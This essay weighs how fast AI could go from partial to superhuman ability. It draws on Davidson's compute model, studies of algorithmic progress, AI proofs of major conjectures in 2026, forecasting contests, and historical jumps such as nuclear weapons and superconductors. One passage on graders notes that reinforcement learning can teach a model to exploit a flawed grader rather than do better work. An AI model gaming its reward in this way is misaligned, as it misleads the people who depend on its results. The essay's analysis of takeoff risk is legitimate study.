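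Yudkowsky's view has held up better on the economy. World output still grows by about 3% a year, even though AI can do a week of programming unaided. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year. If a superintelligence arrived at the end of 2030 and caused world output to double within a year soon afterwards, the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's measure only if a four-year doubling were starting about now.

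But normal growth today doesn't rule that out. In Christiano's example, where AI output triples every year, AI adds only about 2.5 percentage points to growth in the first of the four years, and most of the change comes in the last. Economic statistics don't yet show which of the two views is right. If AI becomes superintelligent within the next three years, they will probably fit Yudkowsky's view better, even if the technology never makes a sudden jump.

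Neither prediction was about the length of the gap. Language models were producing clearly relevant results by 2020 at the latest, when GPT-3 learned tasks from a few examples. More than six years later, they are superhuman in some fields and worse than a competent employee in others. For this paradigm, the gap is already at least three times as long as Byrnes's upper limit. The work has also taken far more than 30 person-years, since OpenAI's report on GPT-4 alone credits over two hundred people. Byrnes could still be right about a different paradigm, but language models are the only general method that has come this far.

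### Davidson's model of the remaining distance

Davidson's model can be used to estimate how long the rest could take, if ability rises smoothly with effective compute. In his model, going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. Raw compute grew by about that factor from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Davidson had reasons to think the distance could be much shorter. A human brain has roughly three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee brain. A language model with three times as many weights should also train on three times as much text, so a step equivalent to the one from chimpanzee to human would take about ten times as much compute. Partly automating a job is also awkward, because its tasks depend on each other and firms need years to reorganise around a machine that does some of them. AI that can readily do a fifth of the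 work without that reorganisation may therefore be nearly good enough to do all of it.

The distance could also be longer. Machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1700, largely farming, using methods that were no use for the rest. AI might likewise do 20% of today's tasks through speed, memory and huge amounts of data, then face tasks where those advantages hardly help. METR's results make this more plausible, since models that can do a week of well-specified programming struggle to design a useful test. Davidson's model measures ability on a single scale, which hides this unevenness.

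If the distance is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI crosses it in four years. If growth rises to a hundredfold a year at the halfway point, the crossing takes three years, two for the first factor of 100 and one for the second.

Tenfold annual growth is hard to sustain without help from AI. Davidson cited estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result in as little as ten months, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. Together these give threefold growth a year. Spending would have to more than triple every year to make up the difference, so a company that spent $1 billion on its largest training run would need to spend about $120 billion on one four years later.

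In Davidson's model, the extra growth comes from AI doing part of the research. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up that research by a factor of 1.3, and AI able to do 40% by a factor of 1.8. In his simulations, this automation made the whole crossing about 2.5 times as fast. Automation helps less with some steps, because people still have to build chip factories and wait for long training runs to finish.

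Davidson also assumed that investors would ignore AI's potential until about 2034. Astral Codex Ten called this far too conservative in June 2023, and investment has since surged. An early surge makes takeoff start sooner, but it could also make takeoff last longer, because companies will already have made the easy increases in spending by the time AI can do a fifth of all work. But Davidson's forecast takeoff is much faster if human-level AI needs less total compute than he estimated. Cutting that estimate by a factor of 100,000 raised his probability of a crossing in under a year from 25% to 40%.

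### Many small gains or a few large ones

Effective compute is a useful measure only if better algorithms act like extra hardware. The usual estimates suggest that algorithms improve steadily, halving the compute needed for a given result every eight or nine months. That is a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Hundreds of small improvements could have produced this gain, in which case a new paradigm might need hundreds of its own.

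In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find those improvements. They removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. They estimated from other studies that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed a further gain of less than 10 times, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

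They found much of the missing gain in the switch from an older kind of network, which reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new design needs C operations to reach some level of ability, and the old one needs C^1.2. At 10¹⁵ operations, the new design is 1,000 times as efficient. At 10²⁵, it is 100,000 times as efficient, even though the design hasn't changed. Someone who compared only the largest models of each year would therefore see steady algorithmic progress, even though it was mostly the hardware that had grown.

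Gundlach and colleagues could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain in this way. Most of it came from the switch to the transformer, and much of the rest came from DeepMind's finding about how to balance model size and the amount of training text. Byrnes drew on this work in his 2026 essay on algorithmic progress. He argued that many other supposed gains in algorithms come from better data, such as examples that companies pay experts to write, or from training small models on the outputs of large ones.

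The estimates are still compatible with the view that progress was steadier. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from small experiments to the largest models, and their data end in 2023, before reasoning models. Even by their account, the smaller innovations multiplied efficiency by a factor approaching 100. Companies have also made many improvements that efficiency estimates don't capture, such as letting a model take in a whole book at once.

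If most of the progress since GPT-2 came from a few changes and greater scale, the time it took is a poor guide to how long the next paradigm would need. It took years to find out what the transformer could do because companies had to buy the chips, build the data centres and collect the text. A successor could use all of these from the start. Developers could take it from a small experiment to the largest scale in one or two training runs, and any advantage that grows with scale would appear almost at once.

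Such a method might also attract little attention before it is scaled up, if small experiments show only a modest improvement or none. Progress would then start late and abruptly, as Byrnes expects, but it would require an enormous data centre, whereas he expects a handful of chips to be enough.

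## Mathematics and forecasting since reasoning models

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of a short gap. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which did well on an exam for strong high-school students. Twenty-six months later, AI models proved two of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science within the same week.

### Training on answers a computer can check

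Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever scored well. In mathematics, one round goes like this:

1. Developers choose a problem whose answer they know.
2. A language model that has already learned from text writes many separate attempts, showing its working.
3. A simple program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.
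4. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Leaving out some refinements, training tries to increase this sum:

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · log pᵢ

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score of all attempts at the problem, and pᵢ is the probability that the model would write attempt i. If the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Nobody has to mark individual steps. Over thousands of problems, habits such as checking a calculation or dropping a hopeless approach appear more often in correct attempts, so training makes them more common.

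The model produces its own practice material and a fixed rule scores it, as with self-play in Go, so the model can learn from solutions that nobody has written down. This is evidence against Byrnes's view that human knowledge caps what language models can do.

Checking only the final answer misses cases where a model reaches the right number by bad reasoning, and it doesn't work for most research problems, which require a proof rather than a number. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, addresses both weaknesses. It checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

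Translating a proof into Lean used to be the slow part. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year project to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose 129-page proof had taken months to verify in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its language model Claude finished a Lean version in 11 days, working largely on its own, and wrote 13 million lines of code.

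### From school exams to open problems

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training, solved 12%.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder. The world's best high-school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems, worth 42 points in total.

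| Olympiad | AI systems | Score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | silver medal, one point below gold |
| 2025 | experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 35 each | the minimum for a gold medal |
| 2026 | systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 each | 7 of 666 contestants did as well |

For the 2024 result, people translated the problems into Lean for the systems, which took up to three days on a single problem. A year later, the models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports the perfect scores of July 2026, and NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* gives the figures for human contestants.

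Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. By July 2026, AI had also started to settle open questions, beginning with the unit distance conjecture in May. OpenAI posted ten more results on August 1 and hundreds of papers on October 6, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Between those dates, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, called this "an incredible accomplishment to say the least".

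### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann found that the pattern of the prime numbers depends on where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

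On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Volunteers confirmed within a day that it is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they made sure that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran several independently written checkers on it. One of these accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

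Alpöge says he combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the matching setting for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof seems to have needed his expertise, unlike other recent AI results.

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a staff member asked Claude that summer to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic wrote on August 10 that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's timeline, which begins with a result that OpenAI published on October 6 and ends with the full proof 41 days later, on November 16.

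### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the rows of a two-by-two grid are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of many more products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a twenty-by-twenty grid. The minus signs make shortcuts possible for the determinant, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows only like a fixed power of the grid's size. VP ≠ VNP means the permanent has no such shortcut.

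Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound in Anthropic's proof. For an n-by-n grid, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A fixed power such as n^k equals 2^(k · log n), and c · (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k · log n however large k is. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, so the true cost may be far above both bounds.

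People contributed much less to the claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP than to the work on the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean code, while Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an example from the same day that involved a model available to outside researchers. Three computer scientists had found the first guaranteed linear-time method for finding a minimum spanning tree, a classic network problem, and credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra.

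A day later, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4), compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving a lower bound of this kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of it, but a proof of one doesn't carry over to the other. According to Computational Complexity, circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers. For example, one can test whether such a circuit always outputs zero by feeding it random numbers, because a formula that isn't zero everywhere is almost never zero at a random point. The corresponding question for logic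 circuits is as hard as any problem in NP. Fortnow therefore considers P versus NP still "far out of reach for man or machine", while Aaronson thinks a proof may be close.

### Two years, five years or seventy

Both proofs solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so November 2026 is a reasonable date for superhuman theorem-proving. Earlier successes left more doubt, because the famous problems AI solved might have been ones that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis removes this doubt, because people had named that problem in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

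The start date is much harder to choose.

| Starting point | Date | Time to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Logic Theorist, an early program, proves theorems in elementary logic | 1956 | 70 years |
| EQP, an automated prover, settles the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra | 1996 | 30 years |
| GPT-f, an OpenAI language model, writes formal proofs | September 2020 | 6 years 2 months |
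| A version of GPT-3 solves school word problems | October 2021 | 5 years 1 month |
| o1 | September 2024 | 2 years 2 months |

The first two programs took a different approach from the later ones, searching through formal steps using rules that people had written. They never became good at mathematics in general. Their dates show how long the field worked on the problem, as the dates of the first Go programs do for Go.

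The year 2021 is the fairest starting point for measuring how long AI took to cross the human range in mathematics. OpenAI gave some of the word problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who solved 60% of them, and its system solved 55%. AI went from slightly below a schoolchild to beyond the best mathematicians in about five years, compared with 30 years or more in chess and Go.

The gap for reinforcement learning on checkable answers was 26 months, or 28 counting from AlphaProof, which had already used Lean to check its proofs. That is just over Byrnes's limit of two years, though he meant superhuman ability at nearly everything and this is one domain. The work also took far more than 30 person-years, since several large companies were doing it at once.

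"Superhuman" here refers only to finding correct proofs. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to each other. Alpöge's outline of his argument made no sense to experts, and one told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". A correct proof can pass a Lean check even if people can't read it.

### What was already in place

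Reinforcement learning could work this quickly partly because companies already had large language models. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, every score equals the average of 0, and the model learns nothing from those attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while one that solves it 0.01% of the time has a chance below 1%. A developer who had tried the method on GPT-2 in 2019 would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

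DeepSeek achieved a large improvement with relatively little extra computation. Reinforcement learning raised one of its models from 16% to over 70% on the same exam that OpenAI had used for o1. This took about 100,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million to train the underlying language model. Most of the model's knowledge also came from that earlier training.

Earlier work by mathematicians also helped. Alpöge's proof builds on Mathlib, a library of basic results in Lean that volunteers had spent years writing, and which already contained a carefully vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, noted that OpenAI's model had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

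After o1, companies kept building larger models and spending more on reinforcement learning, so the 26 months include time spent on data centres as well as on research. The exact contribution of each can't be determined. But the early gains clearly came from the new method, because DeepSeek's model improved so much without any change to the underlying network.

This case is good evidence that a method built on existing models can go from first success to superhuman results in two or three years. It is weaker evidence about a paradigm like the one Byrnes describes, because systems built on that paradigm would have the existing problem sets and proof checkers but would need to learn mathematics from scratch.

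### Forecasting catches up

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof so soon. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the expected date was 2035 just before the announcement, and as late as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, its estimate was 0.05%.

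A single check in Lean is enough to verify a mathematical proof, whereas forecasters wait longer for each answer and learn little from it. Suppose each event on a list has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster correctly says 60% every time while another says 50%. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. On that scale, the better forecaster gains 18 points on the other when an event happens and loses 22 when it doesn't. The lead averages 2 points per question but varies by about 20 either way, so it takes roughly 400 questions before the average lead is twice its standard error.

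AI has still improved very fast at forecasting. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are mostly programs that feed news and instructions to a general language model. In spring 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question, which means they gave the true outcome about 22% more probability on average (for example, 61% instead of 50%). On questions from May to August 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats as a statistical tie.

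In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won it before. A single contest involves a lot of luck, so the comparison between teams is better evidence. It shows AI level with the professionals rather than clearly ahead.

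### Work without quick checks

Developers can avoid some of the wait for forecasting outcomes by using old questions. If a model has only read text from before July, they can train it on events from the following autumn, because the answers are already known. But the supply of such questions is limited, and a single news article from after the event can reveal the answer.

More of the improvement probably came from better language models, which bot builders could switch to whenever a company released one. Training on other tasks had made these models better at weighing evidence and using search tools. If so, skills learned on problems with checkable answers carry over to forecasting, where answers take a long time to check. These skills have made AI about as good at forecasting as the best professionals. It is hard to tell whether they can make it much better, because chance limits how well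 anyone can predict, and even a much better forecaster might score only a few points higher.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. The speed of that improvement would depend largely on how long each test takes. DeepSeek's model went through thousands of rounds of training in little more than a week. If each round took three months to produce results, a thousand rounds would take 250 years. Much of AI research falls between these extremes, since a programming error shows up in seconds but a large training run can take months. OpenAI's agents already succeed at some research tasks far more often than at others.

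Developers can also replace a slow check with a quick but imperfect one, such as a second model that grades the first one's work. The 2025 Olympiad models were an early step in this direction, because no simple program can mark a proof written in English. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's entry, said at the time that progress on such proofs meant going beyond clear-cut rewards. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so if the grader makes mistakes, a model can learn to exploit them instead of doing better work. In a field where results take years, people may not notice this for a long time.

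## Nuclear weapons and other abrupt technological jumps

Most technologies improve gradually, but a few have jumped far ahead of their past trend in a single step. The first nuclear weapons are the most famous example. How often such jumps happen gives a rough idea of how likely one is in AI, before considering what might be special about AI.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts spent several years looking for such discontinuities. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it was worth:

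size of jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since old record

Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the best one known in 1986 worked at up to 35 K (degrees above absolute zero), and that the record had been rising by about 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a new material reached 93 K. At the old rate, that 58 K improvement would have taken 141 years. It took one, so the jump was 140 years. For exponential trends, AI Impacts counted doublings instead of units.

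Grace found ten events that clearly broke with the trend, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Most of the sizes of the jumps below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020).

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
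| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | the same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached by man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
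| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The sizes of some of these jumps depend on how one extrapolates the earlier trend. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate before the *Great Eastern*, and if the trend includes that acceleration, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it.

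About a third of the trends contained at least one of the ten events. This is a loose upper bound on the share for technology in general, because the researchers started with about ninety suggestions of things that might have jumped and investigated the promising ones.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps were big, and Sempere guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which makes 4 technologies in 50, or roughly one in ten. For a technology that does jump, the estimated chance of a jump in any given year was about 1%.

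These judgements were quick and based mostly on Wikipedia articles. Some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies, any one of which could supply the jump. For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance that it ever makes such a jump and 2% a year if it does, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment. Together, these estimates give about a 5% chance of a jump over ten years.

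But AI progresses so fast that a takeoff could be abrupt without a jump worth a century of progress. Davidson's best guess is that going from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them would take only eight years of progress without help from AI. Even if someone made all that progress overnight, AI Impacts would not count it as a moderate discontinuity, which has to be worth at least ten years. The low base rate is therefore very weak evidence about whether the gap could be short.

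The same problem affects the evidence from AI's own past. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess ratings since 1984, or in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won the ImageNet contest in 2012. AlexNet was still a few years ahead of the trend, although the trend was based on only two earlier years.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, for which it calls the base rate "extremely low", but it treats the question as open. Grace (2015) lists the usual arguments on the other side: a single insight can transform software, nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, intelligence may have simple ingredients, and AI could speed up its own development. One way to assess these arguments is to check whether AI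 has anything similar to what caused past jumps.

### Why nuclear weapons were so sudden

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT, an increase of eleven more doublings in one step. By 1960 the figure was five million.

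Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, six years and seven months later. The gap was only two years and seven months if measured from the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in December 1942. That is close to Byrnes's limit in calendar time, but the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

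The jump was so large mainly because chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear weapons release the far greater energy inside the nucleus. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) includes a table of fuels with nothing between the two kinds. The weakest nuclear source listed, tritium, holds about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the strongest chemical one, hydrogen. Even a very wasteful nuclear bomb would therefore release more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive.

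An AI counterpart to nuclear weapons would be a method thousands of times stronger than existing ones, with no methods of intermediate strength. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, sees "no obvious analog in AI", and the record so far supports her. Early neural networks were worse than the hand-written programs they later replaced. The transformer's advantage over older networks was small at first and grew with scale.

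#### Critical mass

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are often thinking of the chain reaction inside a single pile of uranium. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each fission causes k more on average, one fission leads to kⁿ fissions after n rounds. After a thousand rounds, that is 0.00004 when k is 0.99 and about 21,000 when k is 1.01. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out, but above the critical mass it grows explosively.

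Yudkowsky has used the nuclear chain reaction as an analogy for recursive self-improvement. Grace points out that it has little to do with the 7,000-year jump, because older explosives also worked by chain reactions. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, so even if bombs had grown stronger gradually from then until 1945, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

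Critical mass has a clear counterpart in AI. If each improvement helped AI systems find, on average, more than one further improvement of the same size, progress would speed up by itself. AI already helps with AI research, but that alone doesn't show that the average is above one, just as a few fissions in a lump of uranium don't show that it will explode.

Grace later argued that the threshold mattered somewhat more, because it ruled out feeble early bombs. A commenter objected that very weak nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett, for example, had the force of about 10 tons of TNT, less than some conventional explosions. But its warhead weighed only a few tens of kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

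#### Late understanding and huge spending

Physicists mostly came to believe in about 1939 that a bomb was plausible. By then it was already worth building at enormous expense, especially with a world war starting. There had been no earlier period in which governments knew about the idea and spent a little on it each year.

A similar delay can occur in AI if someone discovers a method after companies have already built what it needs. Reasoning models are a mild example, because the reinforcement learning behind them depended on existing strong language models. A new paradigm could likewise benefit from today's data centres if it runs on the same chips.

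The Manhattan Project cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars. Grace estimates that about half of the money went to enriching uranium, using several methods at once in case some failed. She thinks the spending made the bomb arrive sooner but didn't make the jump bigger. If people had known about fission for centuries and spent a little on weapons research each year, they would still have had no nuclear weapons for a long time, and then powerful ones.

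Spending on AI is far larger than this, but it has risen over more than a decade while companies sold weaker systems. A government could still start a crash programme, but it would add to an industry that already spends heavily, whereas the Manhattan Project started from almost nothing.

### Whether the material explains the missing prototypes

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that new technologies usually start out terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first device for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save its first patient. The clearest exception Korzekwa knows of is the nuclear bomb, which worked as a weapon almost immediately.

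Korzekwa attributes this to the Manhattan Project's need to work quickly and secretly with extremely scarce materials. Without those constraints, its engineers would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that 90% of the project's cost went on building factories and producing the material for the bombs, which fits this account.

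One reader of Korzekwa's post strongly disagreed, arguing that a nuclear bomb requires a minimum amount of fissile material, and that once engineers have that much, a weak test device is neither practical nor desirable. The Hiroshima bomb was in effect the crude prototype, with a simple, inefficient design, and it was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

A crude nuclear device could have been too big and heavy to carry, rather than weak in its explosion. One early plutonium design would have been too long to fit in an aircraft. The Hiroshima bomb also used something like a billion dollars' worth of uranium, so its designers had a strong reason not to waste any on experiments.

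Lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over other light sources as nuclear weapons had over TNT. But researchers could build one cheaply, and the first, in 1960, made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Physics allowed a large improvement in both cases, and the cost of trying seems to have determined whether a weak version came first. No nuclear bomb could have been as weak as a chemical one of the same weight. But producing the fissile material was part of the technical progress, and it took most of the effort between the discovery of fission and the bomb.

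The closest equivalent to enriched uranium in AI is the computing power for a large training run. These runs can be expensive, but developers can test most ideas on small models first, and the small models are often useful themselves. Language models have therefore developed more like lasers than like nuclear weapons. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method would run on a few chips, its early versions should be even cheaper to test.

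The gap can be short even when the first version of a technology is weak. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser, it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years, increasing by a factor of about a billion. Within 18 months of its invention, surgeons were using the laser on eyes. Korzekwa expects important new AI methods to also appear first in poor systems and then improve very quickly. Korzekwa drew these patterns from a biased sample of technologies, and estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

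### Aircraft and the Atlantic

In 1903, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Aircraft steadily flew faster and further over the next sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic, because no plane could cross it nonstop.

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times as fast as the best liner, and AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years of progress in the speed of Atlantic crossings. The speed record for aircraft in general had only one jump of more than ten years of progress between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Aircraft had improved gradually for sixteen years, but this affected the Atlantic record only once they could fly far enough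 to cross.

Missiles made a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it has to start out at around 7,000 knots, even on the shortest Atlantic route. The first missile with that range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace notes that anyone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

AI can make a similar jump on work that is worthless until it is complete. Suppose an AI has to get all hundred steps of a job right. At 95% reliability per step, it finishes the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. A modest, steady gain in per-step reliability takes it from almost never finishing the job to usually finishing it.

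The evidence from AI is better for this mechanism than for any of the others. The length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown fairly smoothly for years, but famous mathematical conjectures, which count as solved only when the proof is complete, were solved in quick succession in 2026. Forecasters could see ability rising but misjudged where the threshold was, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.

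Superintelligence could arrive in the same way. An AI that is far better than people at most things isn't superintelligent while it remains bad at a few important ones. Once it overcomes its last serious weakness, it could abruptly become superintelligent, with its other abilities already far beyond human level. But the sudden arrival wouldn't make the gap short. Although the Atlantic crossing record fell in a day, aircraft took sixteen years from the first flight to break it.

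### Superconductors and a supposed limit

After the discovery of superconductors in 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose slowly. The record had reached 23 K by 1973, and it stayed there for thirteen years. The standard theory of superconductivity, from 1957, seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1987) for that year's Nobel Prize in Physics describes how Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller got past the limit. Other researchers were mostly testing metal alloys. Bednorz and Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, switched in 1983 to ceramics containing copper and oxygen, and in April 1986 they reported one that superconducted at 35 K. Hundreds of laboratories began testing similar materials. Within about a year, some had passed 90 K, and by 1988 the record was around 125 K.

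This is the historical jump that most resembles Byrnes's scenario. Two people spent three years, or about six person-years, on an unfashionable approach and overtook decades of research on the usual one. The resemblance is weaker in two respects. Their first result beat the record by only 12 degrees, yet other physicists quickly understood its importance. The larger jump, to 93 K, came from people who had copied the idea, so the discoverers' lead lasted only months.

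Progress then slowed sharply. A National Academies timeline lists a record of 133 K in 1993 for materials at normal pressure, and the next record is 151 K, in 2026. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the 151 K record depends on a state of the material that isn't permanently stable, though it lasts at least three days at 77 K. Byrnes asks what could hold back a new AI method after its first impressive results, and can't think of a good answer. A physicist in 1988 might have found it just as hard to say why superconductors would stall less than halfway to room temperature (about 293 K).

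No theory sets a numerical limit on AI like the one physicists thought theirs set for superconductors. The closest equivalent is the belief that a particular kind of AI can improve only so far. Reasoning models have already exceeded some of the limits that critics expected for language models, but developers built them by adding to the existing approach. No obscure AI method has yet overtaken language models in general ability within a year.

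### Power, cost and usefulness

A jump in one measure may bring no improvement in others. AI Impacts compared the cost of explosives, in 2014 dollars for the equivalent of a ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more early nuclear bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average nuclear bomb by 1946, including development | $111,000 |

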